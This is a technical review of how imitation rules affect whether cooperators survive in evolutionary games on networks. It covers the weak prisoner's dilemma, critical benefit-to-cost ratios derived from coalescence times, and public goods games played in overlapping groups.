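# Imitation and the survival of cooperators in games played on networks

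## The game, the network and the meanings of "probability of imitation"

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the more successful ones tend to multiply. Biologists developed it for animals, whose offspring inherit their parents' behaviour. Among people, and any other agents that can watch one another, a behaviour can spread without births or deaths, because agents copy those who seem to be doing well. Cooperation is a long-standing puzzle in the field. An agent that gives something up to help others ends up worse off than one that takes the help and gives none, so copying should spread the second behaviour. One proposed explanation for how cooperation survives is that agents interact in a network, where they mostly deal with and copy the same few neighbours, rather than meeting at random.

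Whether the network lets cooperators survive depends a great deal on how players copy one another. The literature on this is hard to read because at least five different quantities are called "probability of imitation" or something close to it. Two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the effect of making imitation more likely and both be right, because they varied different quantities.

### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

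The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. In its plainest form, the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and still receives whatever the other player gives. The payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
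| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But whatever the other player does, a player earns exactly c more by defecting than by cooperating.

Most computer simulations use a simpler game, the weak prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
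| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | T | 0 |

The temptation T, a number above 1, is the only thing to vary. The dilemma is "weak" because cooperating with a defector costs nothing compared with defecting against it: both pay 0. Defectors gain only from the cooperators they meet. That makes the two games different in a way no change of units removes, and a threshold for b/c in one does not convert into a threshold for T in the other. (Many simulation papers also write b for the temptation, which invites exactly this mistake.)

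### Play, collect, revise

A network here is a set of agents with links between some of them. Linked agents are neighbours, and k is the number of neighbours an agent has. On a square lattice, which resembles a sheet of graph paper with an agent on every square, k is 4 or 8, depending on whether agents on diagonal squares count as neighbours.

Each agent has one strategy, cooperate or defect, and uses it with all its neighbours. It has no memory and does not plan ahead. In each round, every agent plays the game with each neighbour and collects its payoffs. One or more agents then get a chance to change strategy, usually by copying a nearby agent.

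Some models add up an agent's payoffs over its neighbours, as Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki do in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, while others take the average, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) do in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*. Agents revise their strategies all at once in some models and one at a time in others. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, point out that real agents never revise in perfect synchrony and that dropping the assumption that they do can substantially change how cooperators fare.

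### Five quantities under one name

An agent's revision rate is how often it reconsiders its strategy. One agent might reconsider after about every round and another after about every tenth. Meng and colleagues give each agent its own rate and let its revisions arrive at random moments. In one of their cases the rate is 1/k, where k is the agent's number of neighbours, so well-connected agents seldom reconsider. An agent with a high revision rate does not necessarily change its strategy often, because it may well copy a neighbour who was already doing the same thing.

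A different quantity is how strictly copying follows payoffs. The usual model, a logistic curve that physicists call the Fermi function, has the revising agent pick one neighbour at random and copy it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/K)),

where the gap is the neighbour's payoff minus the agent's own and K is the noise. Some typical values:

| Payoff gap | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 2 | K = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
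| −1 (neighbour earns less) | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

So an agent who sees a neighbour earning 1 more copies it 88% of the time at K = 0.5, but only 62% of the time at K = 2. Many papers write the formula with a selection strength equal to 1/K. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) notes that copying is deterministic at infinite strength and that payoffs have no influence at zero strength. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) uses "imitation probability function" for the whole curve relating the payoff gap to the chance of copying, which is one source of the confusion over terms.

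The formula depends only on the ratio of the payoff gap to the noise K, so a value of K is hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, summed payoffs are four times averaged ones, so K = 0.4 with sums gives the same model as K = 0.1 with averages.

Then there is the information that goes into the choice: how many neighbours the agent looks at, and how much weight its own payoff gets. One agent might compare itself with a single random neighbour, while another surveys all four and ignores its own result. Wang and colleagues put these cases into one formula. The revising agent observes s of its neighbours and copies a particular one, j, with probability

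(1 − θ)F(j) / [(1 − θ) × (sum of F over the s neighbours) + θ × s × F(own)].

F is success, which grows exponentially with payoff, and θ is the weight on the agent's own result. If the agent copies nobody, it keeps its strategy. Setting s = k and θ = 0 gives the death-birth rule, in which the agent drops its own strategy and chooses among all its neighbours in proportion to their success. Setting s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1) gives the imitation rule, in which the agent's own strategy gets the same weight as each neighbour's. With s = 1 and θ = 1/2, the formula reduces to F(j) / (F(j) + F(own)), the logistic curve above, also known as the pairwise comparison rule. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) extends the idea to games played in groups, with two parameters for how much a revising agent samples.

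If s = 1 and θ = 0, the agent copies the one neighbour it sees, whatever that neighbour earned. This is payoff-blind copying, and its share of all copying is a fourth possible meaning of "the probability of imitation". Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, call this share q. With probability q an agent adopts the strategy of a random neighbour. Otherwise it copies its highest-earning neighbour, if that neighbour earned more than it did.

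A payoff-blind share and noise affect imitation differently when payoff gaps are large. At K = 0.5, an agent practically never copies a neighbour who earns 10 less, since the chance is about two in a billion. But an agent that copies blindly three times in ten does so however much less the neighbour earns.

The last meaning is the imitation share, the fraction of revisions made by copying rather than by some other rule. An agent might copy in four revisions out of five and in the fifth calculate whether switching would raise its payoff. Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, instead split the population. A fixed fraction of agents always copies, using the logistic formula with K = 0.1. Instead of copying, each of the others calculates the payoff it would have received with the opposite strategy if its neighbours had kept theirs, and switches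 with a probability that rises with the gain. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), every agent can do either, changing strategy for outside reasons with probability μ and turning to a neighbour with probability 1 − μ. The paper considers values of μ up to 0.9, at which only one revision in ten involves looking at a neighbour.

Some models don't fit any one of these categories. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) vary the probability that an agent copies a random neighbour with a higher payoff, with a chance proportional to the payoff difference, instead of copying the agent with the highest payoff in its neighbourhood. Both rules use payoffs, so this probability changes strictness and information together. Most models also assume that an agent keeps the same rule for life, which *When groups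 attract* (2026) questions because people adjust how they learn.

### Why copying removes cooperators when everyone meets everyone

In a well-mixed population, there is no network and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* sets out the standard treatment, which also assumes that there are very many agents, that they all use the same revision rule, and that they revise rarely compared with how often they play, so that luck in individual meetings averages out. We then only need to track x, the share of cooperators.

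Let each agent revise once per unit of time on average, comparing itself with a random other agent by the logistic formula. Nothing can change unless the two play different strategies. The chance that the reviser is a defector looking at a cooperator is (1 − x)x, and the chance of the reverse is x(1 − x), the same number. So everything hangs on which of the two copies more readily. Write g for the average payoff of defectors minus that of cooperators. A defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/K)), a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/K)), and the first minus the second comes to −tanh(g/2K). (The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument.) The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

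dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(g/2K).

Defectors earn more in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, so g is positive and x falls from any starting point at any finite noise. Szabó and colleagues derive this equation and draw the same conclusion.

In the donation game, with payoffs averaged over meetings, a cooperator earns bx − c and a defector earns bx. The gap is always c, so no benefit b, however large, can help cooperators. If the gap is 1 and K = 0.5, cooperators fall from 50% of the population to 1% in ln(99)/tanh(1), or about 6 units of time. The same fall takes 4.6 units with K = 0.1, nearly 19 with K = 2 and about 92 with K = 10, so more noise slows the decline of cooperators but does not prevent it.

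The same goes for the revision rate. If every agent revises half as often, the fall takes 12 units instead of 6 and ends in the same place. A payoff-blind share also only slows the fall, since blind copying converts as many agents one way as the other. If 30% of copying is blind, the rate drops by 30% and the fall takes about 8.6 units. Changing the imitation share does alter the end state, because agents that try strategies for themselves can bring back one that nobody plays any more, which copying can never do. If all agents in this example calculated for themselves by the same logistic formula, cooperators would settle at 12%, the rate at which agents make the costly choice by mistake.

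In the weak dilemma, extinction is just as certain but much slower. Defectors gain only from cooperators, so their payoff advantage over cooperators is (T − 1)x, which shrinks as cooperators become rare. With T = 1.4 and K = 0.5, cooperators take roughly 250 time units to fall from 50% to 1% of the population. A simulation that stops early can therefore show surviving cooperators that would eventually die out.

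### Two meanings of survival

When authors write that cooperation survives or evolves, they may have either of two outcomes in mind.

Fixation is the takeover of the whole population by one strategy. It eventually happens in any finite population where copying involves chance and nothing else introduces new strategies, because copying cannot change a population in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects. If payoffs had no influence, a single cooperator among N agents on a regular network would take over with probability 1/N, since every agent's strategy would be equally likely to prevail. Wang and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues, therefore say that selection favours the emergence of cooperation when the probability exceeds 1/N. Many mathematical results give a critical ratio, the value of b/c above which this happens. A favoured cooperator can still be very likely to fail, since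 in a population of 100, a lone cooperator that takes over only 1.1% of the time counts as favoured.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) gives an explicit formula for the probability that cooperators take over a well-mixed population, valid at any noise and any number of initial cooperators. Its example has 20 agents and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a constant 2 per game for everyone. Payoffs are summed over all 19 opponents, so a defector earns 21 more than a cooperator in every mixed state. If the population starts with ten of each and copying ignores payoffs, cooperators take over in half of all runs. From the same start, the formula gives them a probability of about 11% at K = 100 and less than one in a billion at K = 10. Cooperators can therefore take over a small population by chance, but only if copying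 depends very weakly on payoffs.

The other meaning is a lasting mixture, in which cooperators and defectors persist side by side in a large population. Most lattice simulations look for this. Szabó and colleagues ran lattices from 400 to 2,000 agents on a side, up to four million agents, and recorded the share of cooperators once it had stopped drifting. Such a mixture is temporary in any finite population where copying involves chance, but it can last so long that this hardly matters. Vilone and colleagues studied random networks with about five neighbours per agent, where agents copied blindly half the time and otherwise copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. They found that the time to uniformity grew exponentially with N, and estimated that each additional 1,000 agents multiplies this time by about 25.

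These are answers to different questions. A cooperator can have a better than 1/N chance of taking over and still be far more likely to die out, and a third of a huge population can keep cooperating with no prospect of takeover.

### How a network can change the result

The well-mixed calculation fails on a network because cooperators and defectors no longer have the same mix of neighbours. If players copy their neighbours, a cooperator who is copied gains a cooperating neighbour, and clusters of cooperators form. Cooperators inside a cluster earn payoffs from one another, while defectors can exploit only those at the edge. This advantage, called network reciprocity, requires enough links. Szabó and colleagues note that cooperators still die out on a simple line of agents, because a cooperator at the border has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 1, while the defector next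 to it earns at least T. In two dimensions, a cooperator can have several cooperating neighbours and earn more than the defector next to it.

Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 model made this idea famous. Each square of a lattice holds a cooperator or a defector, who plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with the players on the eight surrounding squares. All squares then update at once, each taking the strategy of the highest scorer among its current occupant and the eight neighbours. This rule, best-neighbour copying, is deterministic.

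In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works out the consequences by counting each player's cooperating neighbours. A lone cooperator scores 0 and disappears in one step. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3, while a defector outside touches at most two of them and scores at most 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2. At the corner of a large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators, a defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T, which is more than the 8 scored by a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours once T exceeds 8/5. A defector on a straight side touches only three cooperators, and its score of 3T is less than the 5 scored by the cooperator facing it as long as T is below 5/3. Between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors therefore advance at corners and retreat along edges, and clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break up without end.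 From most starting patterns, the share of cooperators settles near 30%, although the same payoffs would wipe them out in a well-mixed population. Outside this range, the final share depends strongly on the starting pattern, with cooperators dominant at lower T and defectors at higher T.

May's 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance* places the shifting mixture between T = 1.8 and T = 2, with about 31.8% cooperators. The two accounts differ only because in May's version each square also plays against itself, which adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. The corner condition then becomes 5T > 9 and the edge condition 3T < 6.

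Researchers disputed how much of this comes from the lattice and how much from the strict copying rule. May reported that cooperators and defectors persist together over a broad band of T even when winning involves chance, when squares change one at a time, and when agents sit at irregular positions. Roca and colleagues hold that the strong effect is specific to best-neighbour copying and shrinks greatly under imitation rules that involve chance. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a mixture can persist under looser copying over a much narrower range of T. Szabó and colleagues, using the logistic formula on the square lattice, found lasting mixtures only below a threshold of T that varies with the noise.

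## Mathematical analysis: whose payoffs are compared before copying

When copying follows payoffs closely, as in Nowak and May's lattice model, researchers have no general formula for what happens to cooperators and have to simulate the model. When payoffs influence copying only slightly, the prospects of a single cooperator can be calculated exactly on any network. The result depends mostly on whose payoffs an agent compares before it copies. Cooperators can have the advantage if agents compare two or more neighbours with one another, but never if each agent compares itself with one neighbour, however large the benefit b.

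In this literature, "probability of imitation" therefore means the chance that an agent copies a particular neighbour, given whose payoffs it compares. In these models, all agents reconsider their strategies equally often, though unequal revision rates can shift the thresholds considerably. Except in the group games discussed later, the game is the donation game, with payoffs averaged over neighbours.

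### One cooperator among defectors

Analyses usually start with a population of N defectors in which one agent, picked at random, becomes a cooperator. They then compare the probability that cooperators take over with 1/N, the probability if payoffs had no influence. Calculating the first probability exactly requires one equation for every arrangement containing both cooperators and defectors. Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, count 2^N − 2 such arrangements, or about 10^30 for 100 agents.

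Weak selection gets around this. Suppose the noise K is very large compared with any difference in payoffs, so that copying is almost payoff-blind.

Take a network where everyone has k neighbours. Under the death-birth rule, the chance that the revising agent copies neighbour j is then approximately

(1/k) × [1 + (payoff of j − average payoff of the k neighbours)/K].

Agent j competes to be copied with the other neighbours of the same revising agent, who are two steps from j on the network. Cooperators therefore spread if, on average over a run, a cooperator earns more than an agent reached by two random steps from it.

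The corrections are too small to have much effect on where cooperators sit during a run. To a first approximation, one can therefore calculate how strategies are arranged as if payoffs did not affect copying, then add up the small effects that payoffs would have had along the way. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* to derive a formula for any network.

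### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

The remaining step is to find how often two agents a given distance apart have the same strategy. Under payoff-blind copying, an agent got its strategy from a random neighbour, who got it from a random neighbour of its own, and so on, so tracing a strategy backwards in time gives a random walk on the network. Tracing the strategies of two agents gives two walks, which merge when they reach the same agent, the common ancestor. The time until they merge is the coalescence time.

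Because the run began with only one cooperator, two agents can both be cooperators only if both their histories lead back to it, which means that their walks have met. Pairs whose walks take long to meet therefore spend a long time with different strategies. Allen and colleagues prove that the time a pair spends with different strategies equals, on average, the time its walks take to meet, if at each tick one of the two walkers, picked at random, takes a step.

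Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times of two agents at the ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. On a network where everyone has k neighbours, these times follow from two facts.

Two walkers that start at the same agent take N ticks on average to meet again. In the long run they visit all N² pairs of positions equally often, and in N of those pairs both are at the same agent, so they meet on one tick in N.

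The other fact concerns what happens when a walk gets one step longer. If its two ends are at different agents, the extra step is just one tick of the process that brings them together, so the expected time left falls by 1. If the walk has come back to its starting point, the time left was 0 and becomes N − 1. Putting the cases together,

t after n + 1 steps = t after n steps − 1 + N × (chance that an n-step walk ends where it began).

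A walk is at its starting point with probability 1 after zero steps, 0 after one step and 1/k after two steps, so t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3.

Now compare a cooperator with an agent two steps away. The cooperator always pays c, and the other agent pays it only while it is a cooperator too, so the cooperator carries an extra cost for a time t₂. The cooperator receives b from its direct neighbours when they cooperate. The other agent receives b from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator and have a different strategy from it for longer. The cooperator's advantage in benefits is therefore b(t₃ − t₁), and its chance of taking over is

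1/N + [b(t₃ − t₁) − c t₂] / (2NK),

with an error that becomes negligible as K grows. The bracket is positive when b/c exceeds t₂/(t₃ − t₁), which for the death-birth rule gives a critical ratio of

k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

For N = 100 and k = 6, the coalescence times are 99, 98 and about 113.7, so the critical ratio is 98/14.7, or 6.68. With c = 1 and K = 100, a cooperator who gives b = 10 takes over the population 1.24% of the time, compared with 1% by pure chance. At b = 3, it does so only 0.73% of the time.

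The formula requires N to be more than twice k. If half or more of the population are neighbours of each agent, the ratio is infinite or negative, and no benefit is large enough.

### One more cooperating neighbour

As N grows, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) tends to k. This gives the best-known result in the field, that selection favours cooperators if b/c is larger than the number of neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) derived it in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, ten years before the general formula, using a different method that tracks pairs of neighbouring agents and ignores larger patterns. Their derivation assumes a very large population and a network without closed loops. In small populations, the simple rule sets the threshold too low. With 100 agents and ten neighbours each, it gives 10, while the exact threshold is 12.25.

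The older method shows roughly why the threshold is k. When a defector becomes a cooperator, one of its neighbours is certainly a cooperator, the one it copied, and its other k − 1 neighbours are those of a former defector. When a cooperator becomes a defector, one of its neighbours is the defector it copied, and the other k − 1 are those of a former cooperator. The number of links between cooperators stays constant only if the links gained in the first case balance those lost in the second. This requires a cooperator to have, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a defector has.

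When a revising agent has a cooperator on one side and a defector on the other, it treats both alike, so its own strategy does not affect the comparison. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours but gains b from having one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, so it earns more if b > kc.

Agents who copy a cooperator become cooperators themselves, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators as neighbours. Under weak selection, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, however many neighbours each agent has. A cooperator gives up some payoff for each neighbour it helps, so having more neighbours increases its loss without increasing this advantage.

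### Comparing oneself with a neighbour

Under the pairwise comparison rule, the revising agent weighs its own payoff against one neighbour's, so the contest is between direct neighbours. A cooperator gains ground only if it earns more than an agent one step away, and the same reasoning with every walk one step shorter gives the condition

b(t₂ − t₁) − c t₁ > 0.

But t₂ − t₁ is −1, so the left side is −b − c(N − 1), which is negative for every positive b and c. The critical ratio is 1 − N, or −99 with 100 agents. A negative ratio means that selection cannot favour cooperators, however large the benefit. It would favour spite, which is incurring a cost to harm one's neighbours, if the harm were more than N − 1 times the cost. In this setting, raising b slightly hurts cooperators, because a cooperator's direct neighbour always receives b from it and may incur no cost itself.

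The ratio of −99 does not depend on k and is the same as for a well-mixed population of 100. Under weak selection, the network makes no difference when agents compare themselves with one neighbour.

Biologists use another rule, called birth-death, in which an agent chosen from the whole population in proportion to its success passes its strategy to a random neighbour. On a regular network, this rule also reduces to a contest between direct neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that it never favours cooperators. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved the same for any initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors, not just a single cooperator.

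### How much weight an agent gives its own payoff

Death-birth and pairwise comparison differ in two respects at once: how many neighbours the agent sees, and whether its own payoff counts. Wang and colleagues separated the two by varying s, the number of neighbours observed, and θ, the weight on the agent's own result. They find that selection favours cooperators if

2θ × [b(t₂ − t₁) − c t₁] + A × [b(t₃ − t₁) − c t₂] > 0, where A = (1 − θ) k(s − 1) / (s(k − 1)).

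The brackets are the two contests already described, with direct neighbours and with agents two steps away. The factor of 2 is there because a cooperator competes with a direct neighbour on two occasions: when the cooperator revises and may keep its strategy, and when the neighbour revises and may copy it. Putting in the coalescence times gives

critical ratio = [2θ(N − 1) + A(N − 2)] / [A(N/k − 2) − 2θ].

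For 100 agents with six neighbours each, the formula yields these values:

| What the revising agent compares | s | θ | Critical ratio, N = 100 | Very large N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six neighbours (death-birth rule) | 6 | 0 | 6.68 | 6 |
| Two of the neighbours | 2 | 0 | 6.68 | 6 |
| All six neighbours and itself, equally (imitation rule) | 6 | 1/7 | 9.14 | 8 |
| Three neighbours and itself, equally | 3 | 1/4 | 13.0 | 11 |
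| Two neighbours and itself, equally | 2 | 1/3 | 20.2 | 16 |
| One neighbour and itself, equally (pairwise comparison) | 1 | 1/2 | −99 (never) | never |

The imitation rule needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of about k + 2 in a large population, as Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006. They explained the extra 2 by what happens at the edge of a cluster, where defectors earn more than cooperators. When agents count their own payoffs, these defectors are therefore more likely than the cooperators to keep their strategy.

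For a given number of observed neighbours, the threshold rises steeply with θ. If the agents in the example look at all six neighbours but give their own payoff a weight of one half, the threshold ratio is 23.4. Above a weight of 0.88, no ratio is high enough. Cooperators do best when agents ignore their own payoffs completely, provided each agent sees at least two neighbours and so does not copy blindly.

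When agents ignore their own payoffs, the threshold is the same whether they look at two neighbours or all six, because in both cases the only contest is between agents two steps apart. But the two rules are not equally good for cooperators, because the strength of that contest, A, is 1 for six neighbours and 0.6 for two. In the earlier example with b = 10 and K = 100, the probability that cooperators take over is 1.24% if agents look at all six neighbours and 1.15% if they look at two.

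When agents count their own payoffs, observing more neighbours helps cooperators, but each additional neighbour helps less. Wang and colleagues tested populations of 100 agents with five neighbours each, comparing a version in which everyone observed exactly three neighbours with others in which the number varied between one and five but still averaged three. The variation made no difference when agents ignored their own payoffs (θ = 0), but it made it harder for cooperators to succeed when agents counted themselves equally. The formula gives a threshold of 10.3 if everyone observes three neighbours, 15.6 if they observe two and 8.6 if they observe four, so observing one fewer neighbour hurts cooperators more than observing one more helps them.

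In simulations on networks where the number of neighbours varied around an average of six, the ordering of the rules stayed the same. For agents who ignored their own payoffs, the thresholds changed only modestly, to about 7.2 on networks with a few highly connected agents and about 6.4 on "small-world" networks, where most links are local and a few are long-distance.

### Networks where agents differ

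On an irregular network, Allen and colleagues' formula for the death-birth rule is still t₂/(t₃ − t₁). The coalescence times no longer have a simple expression, but they can be found by solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of agents. For 100 agents that means 4,950 equations, which a computer solves easily. The only other change is that the random walks that define t₁, t₂ and t₃ start from an agent picked with probability proportional to its number of links.

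On large networks that meet a technical condition, the critical ratio is roughly 1 divided by the average chance that a two-step walk returns to its start. This is the chance that if you pick one of your neighbours, that neighbour would pick you, which the number of neighbours alone doesn't capture. With k equal neighbours the chance is 1/k, so the critical ratio is roughly k, as in the simple rule.

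Links can differ in strength, however. Suppose everyone has six neighbours but deals with one of them ten times as often as with each of the others, and copies in the same proportions. The formula then gives a critical ratio of about 2.1 in a large population, instead of 6. As the strong link gets stronger, the ratio approaches 1, and any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses the term "effective degree" for the number of neighbours adjusted for link strength in this way, on networks where every agent's links have the same total strength.

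In a star, where one hub links to many outer agents who have no other links, cooperators are never favoured, because all walks with an odd number of steps are equivalent and so t₃ equals t₁. If the hubs of two large stars are joined, the critical ratio is 5/2, so adding a single link can allow cooperators to be favoured. Allen and colleagues also computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit favoured cooperators, and the benefit required varied widely among networks with the same average number of neighbours.

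Meng and Masuda found that removing one link lowered the threshold in most cases and adding one tended to raise it, which fits the idea that cooperators do better with fewer neighbours. The method also extends to more complicated games. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses meeting times of two and three walks to find critical ratios when the game changes during play.

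### How far the thresholds reach

These results are exact only in the limit where the effect of payoffs on copying approaches zero. Allen and colleagues tested them away from that limit by simulating four kinds of irregular network of 100 agents. With c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.025 (K = 40), cooperating lowered an agent's success by 2.5%, and the calculated thresholds were still highly accurate. The researchers chose 2.5% because experimenters had measured a reduction of that size for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

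For arbitrary selection strength, they cite a proof that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, meaning that a large class of problems widely believed to be hard is in fact easy. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) also write, in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, that theoretical methods for strong selection are lacking.

Whether cooperators survive can depend on the strength of selection. The weak-selection result extends from the donation game to any game between two players with two strategies. For pairwise comparison in the weak prisoner's dilemma, it implies that defectors always have the advantage, since cooperators would need a temptation T below (N − 2)/N, and T is above 1 by definition. Yet Szabó and colleagues simulated the same game with the same copying rule on a square lattice and found that cooperators and defectors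 coexisted at low noise. The two results are consistent because weak selection describes agents whose copying is close to a coin toss, while the lattice simulations describe agents who usually copy a neighbour with a higher payoff.

A takeover probability also does not measure how long cooperators last in the runs they eventually lose, or how many there are in the meantime, so the calculation misses any lasting mixture.

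A lower critical ratio is not always better for cooperators. The ratio marks the point at which the takeover probability passes 1/N, but not how fast the probability rises after that. Cooperators on one network can need a smaller benefit to reach that point than on another, yet have a smaller chance of taking over once the benefit is large. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two irregular populations of 50 agents and concludes that the critical ratio gives only partial information. The same is true when comparing copying rules, as the earlier example of agents who see two neighbours or six showed.

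### Games played in groups

In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all members of the group, including those who contributed nothing. In a group of m, a cooperator gets back r/m of its own contribution, so the game is a dilemma when r is above 1 and below m. The critical value is now the r above which selection favours cooperators.

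Wang and colleagues let every agent organise one such group with its k neighbours, so each agent plays in k + 1 groups of k + 1 members and shares pots with its neighbours' neighbours. The threshold now depends on how far these overlap with the agent's own neighbours. The clustering coefficient C, the chance that two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other, measures this overlap. In the donation game, clustering has no effect on the threshold.

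For agents that ignore their own payoff and see at least two neighbours, the critical r is

(k + 1)²(N − 2) / ([(k − 1)C + k + 3]N − 2(k + 1)²).

For pairwise comparison it is (k + 1)(N − 1)/(N − k − 1), whatever the clustering. Every other rule in the family lies between the two. In a population of 100, the formulas give:

| Neighbours k | Clustering C | Group size | Critical r, own payoff ignored | Critical r, pairwise comparison |
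| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 16 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 16 | 19.5 | 18.9 |

The order reverses in the last row. With little clustering, cooperators do better when agents count their own payoffs and look at fewer neighbours. Wang and colleagues confirmed this reversal in simulations. They argue that clusters of cooperators are fragile on such a network because defectors can exploit them through the many groups that reach outside the cluster, so cooperators benefit from holding on to their strategy.

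This result is narrower than it sounds, because the order flips only if C is below (k² + k + 2 − 2N)/((N − 1)(k − 1)), which is negative unless k² + k + 2 exceeds 2N. That requires at least 14 neighbours per agent in a population of 100, and at least 141 in a population of 10,000. The critical r for pairwise comparison is also always above the group size k + 1, where a contributor gets back more than it puts in and there is no dilemma. Where the order flips, all the other rules need an even larger r. So within the range where the public goods game is a dilemma, counting one's own payoff never makes the odds favour cooperators when ignoring it would not.

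### Which groups an agent looks at

People often belong to several separate groups, such as a workplace and a sports club. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* models this with agents who each belong to h groups of m members. An agent revising its strategy picks some of its groups, looks at a fixed number of members in each, and copies one of them with probability proportional to that member's success. The number of groups and the number of members consulted in each define a family of rules. Under weak selection, these two numbers affect cooperators only through what the paper calls information diversity, the probability that two of the consulted agents, picked at random, come from different groups.

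With six groups of four members per agent, in a large population, the paper's formula gives these thresholds for the public goods game:

| Groups looked at | Members consulted in each | Information diversity | Critical r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.59 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.00 |

Cooperators do better when agents consult one member in each of two groups than when they consult six agents in three groups. If agents look only inside one group, cooperators need r = 4, the group size, so the network does not help them while the game is a dilemma. The reason is the same as in the earlier contest between direct neighbours: two members of a group share its pot equally, so the one who did not contribute comes out ahead in that group.

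It also explains why the number of observed neighbours made no difference in the donation game when agents ignored their own payoffs. In that game, every link is a separate group of two, so any two of an agent's neighbours come from different groups.

Including one's own payoff always lowers diversity, since the agent belongs to every group it looks at. For an agent who consults one member in each of two groups, the threshold rises from 3.37 to 3.76. The paper proves that higher diversity favours cooperators in every social dilemma with groups of a fixed size, as long as all agents belong to equally many groups. In simulations the pattern also held on irregular networks, including one built from the membership of US Senate committees. In a game where group members share the cost of producing a common benefit, some networks were worse for cooperators than a well-mixed population under low-diversity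 copying rules but better under high-diversity ones.

### Copying successful people or successful groups

An agent could also judge by the success of a whole group. *When groups attract* compares three copying rules. Under individual copying, the agent picks one of its groups at random, then copies a member with probability proportional to that member's success. Under group copying, it picks a group with probability proportional to the group's average success, then copies a random member. The third rule uses success at both stages.

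Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, but groups with many cooperators earn more than groups with few. Individual copying compares the payoffs of agents within a group, while group copying compares only the payoffs of whole groups. For agents who each belong to two groups of four in a large population, the paper's approximate formulas give a critical r of 4 for individual copying, 3.1 for the combined rule and 1.6 for group copying. The value for individual copying is again the group size, as expected for a rule that compares members of a single group.

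Here, selection favours cooperators if they make up more than half the population on average in the long run. Takeover is not the test because agents sometimes switch to a random strategy, so no strategy disappears for good. By this standard, the three rules ranked in the same order on all 24 real-world networks the paper examined, from co-authorship to email. On five networks of political collaboration, the average critical r, expressed as a fraction of average group size, was 0.10 for group copying, 0.85 for the combined rule and 1.21 for individual copying. Because the last figure is above 1, individual copying on average favoured cooperators on these five networks only once the game was no longer a dilemma.

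In the paper, agents can copy a role model's copying rule along with its behaviour, so the three rules compete. Cooperators then tended to end up with group copying, the rule that helps them, and defectors with the others, because an agent who copies from successful groups is more likely to remain a cooperator. In a co-authorship network of historians, cooperators using group copying made up 15.1% of the population, while those using each of the other two rules made up about 12.8%. Cooperators were still a minority there, at about 41% in total.

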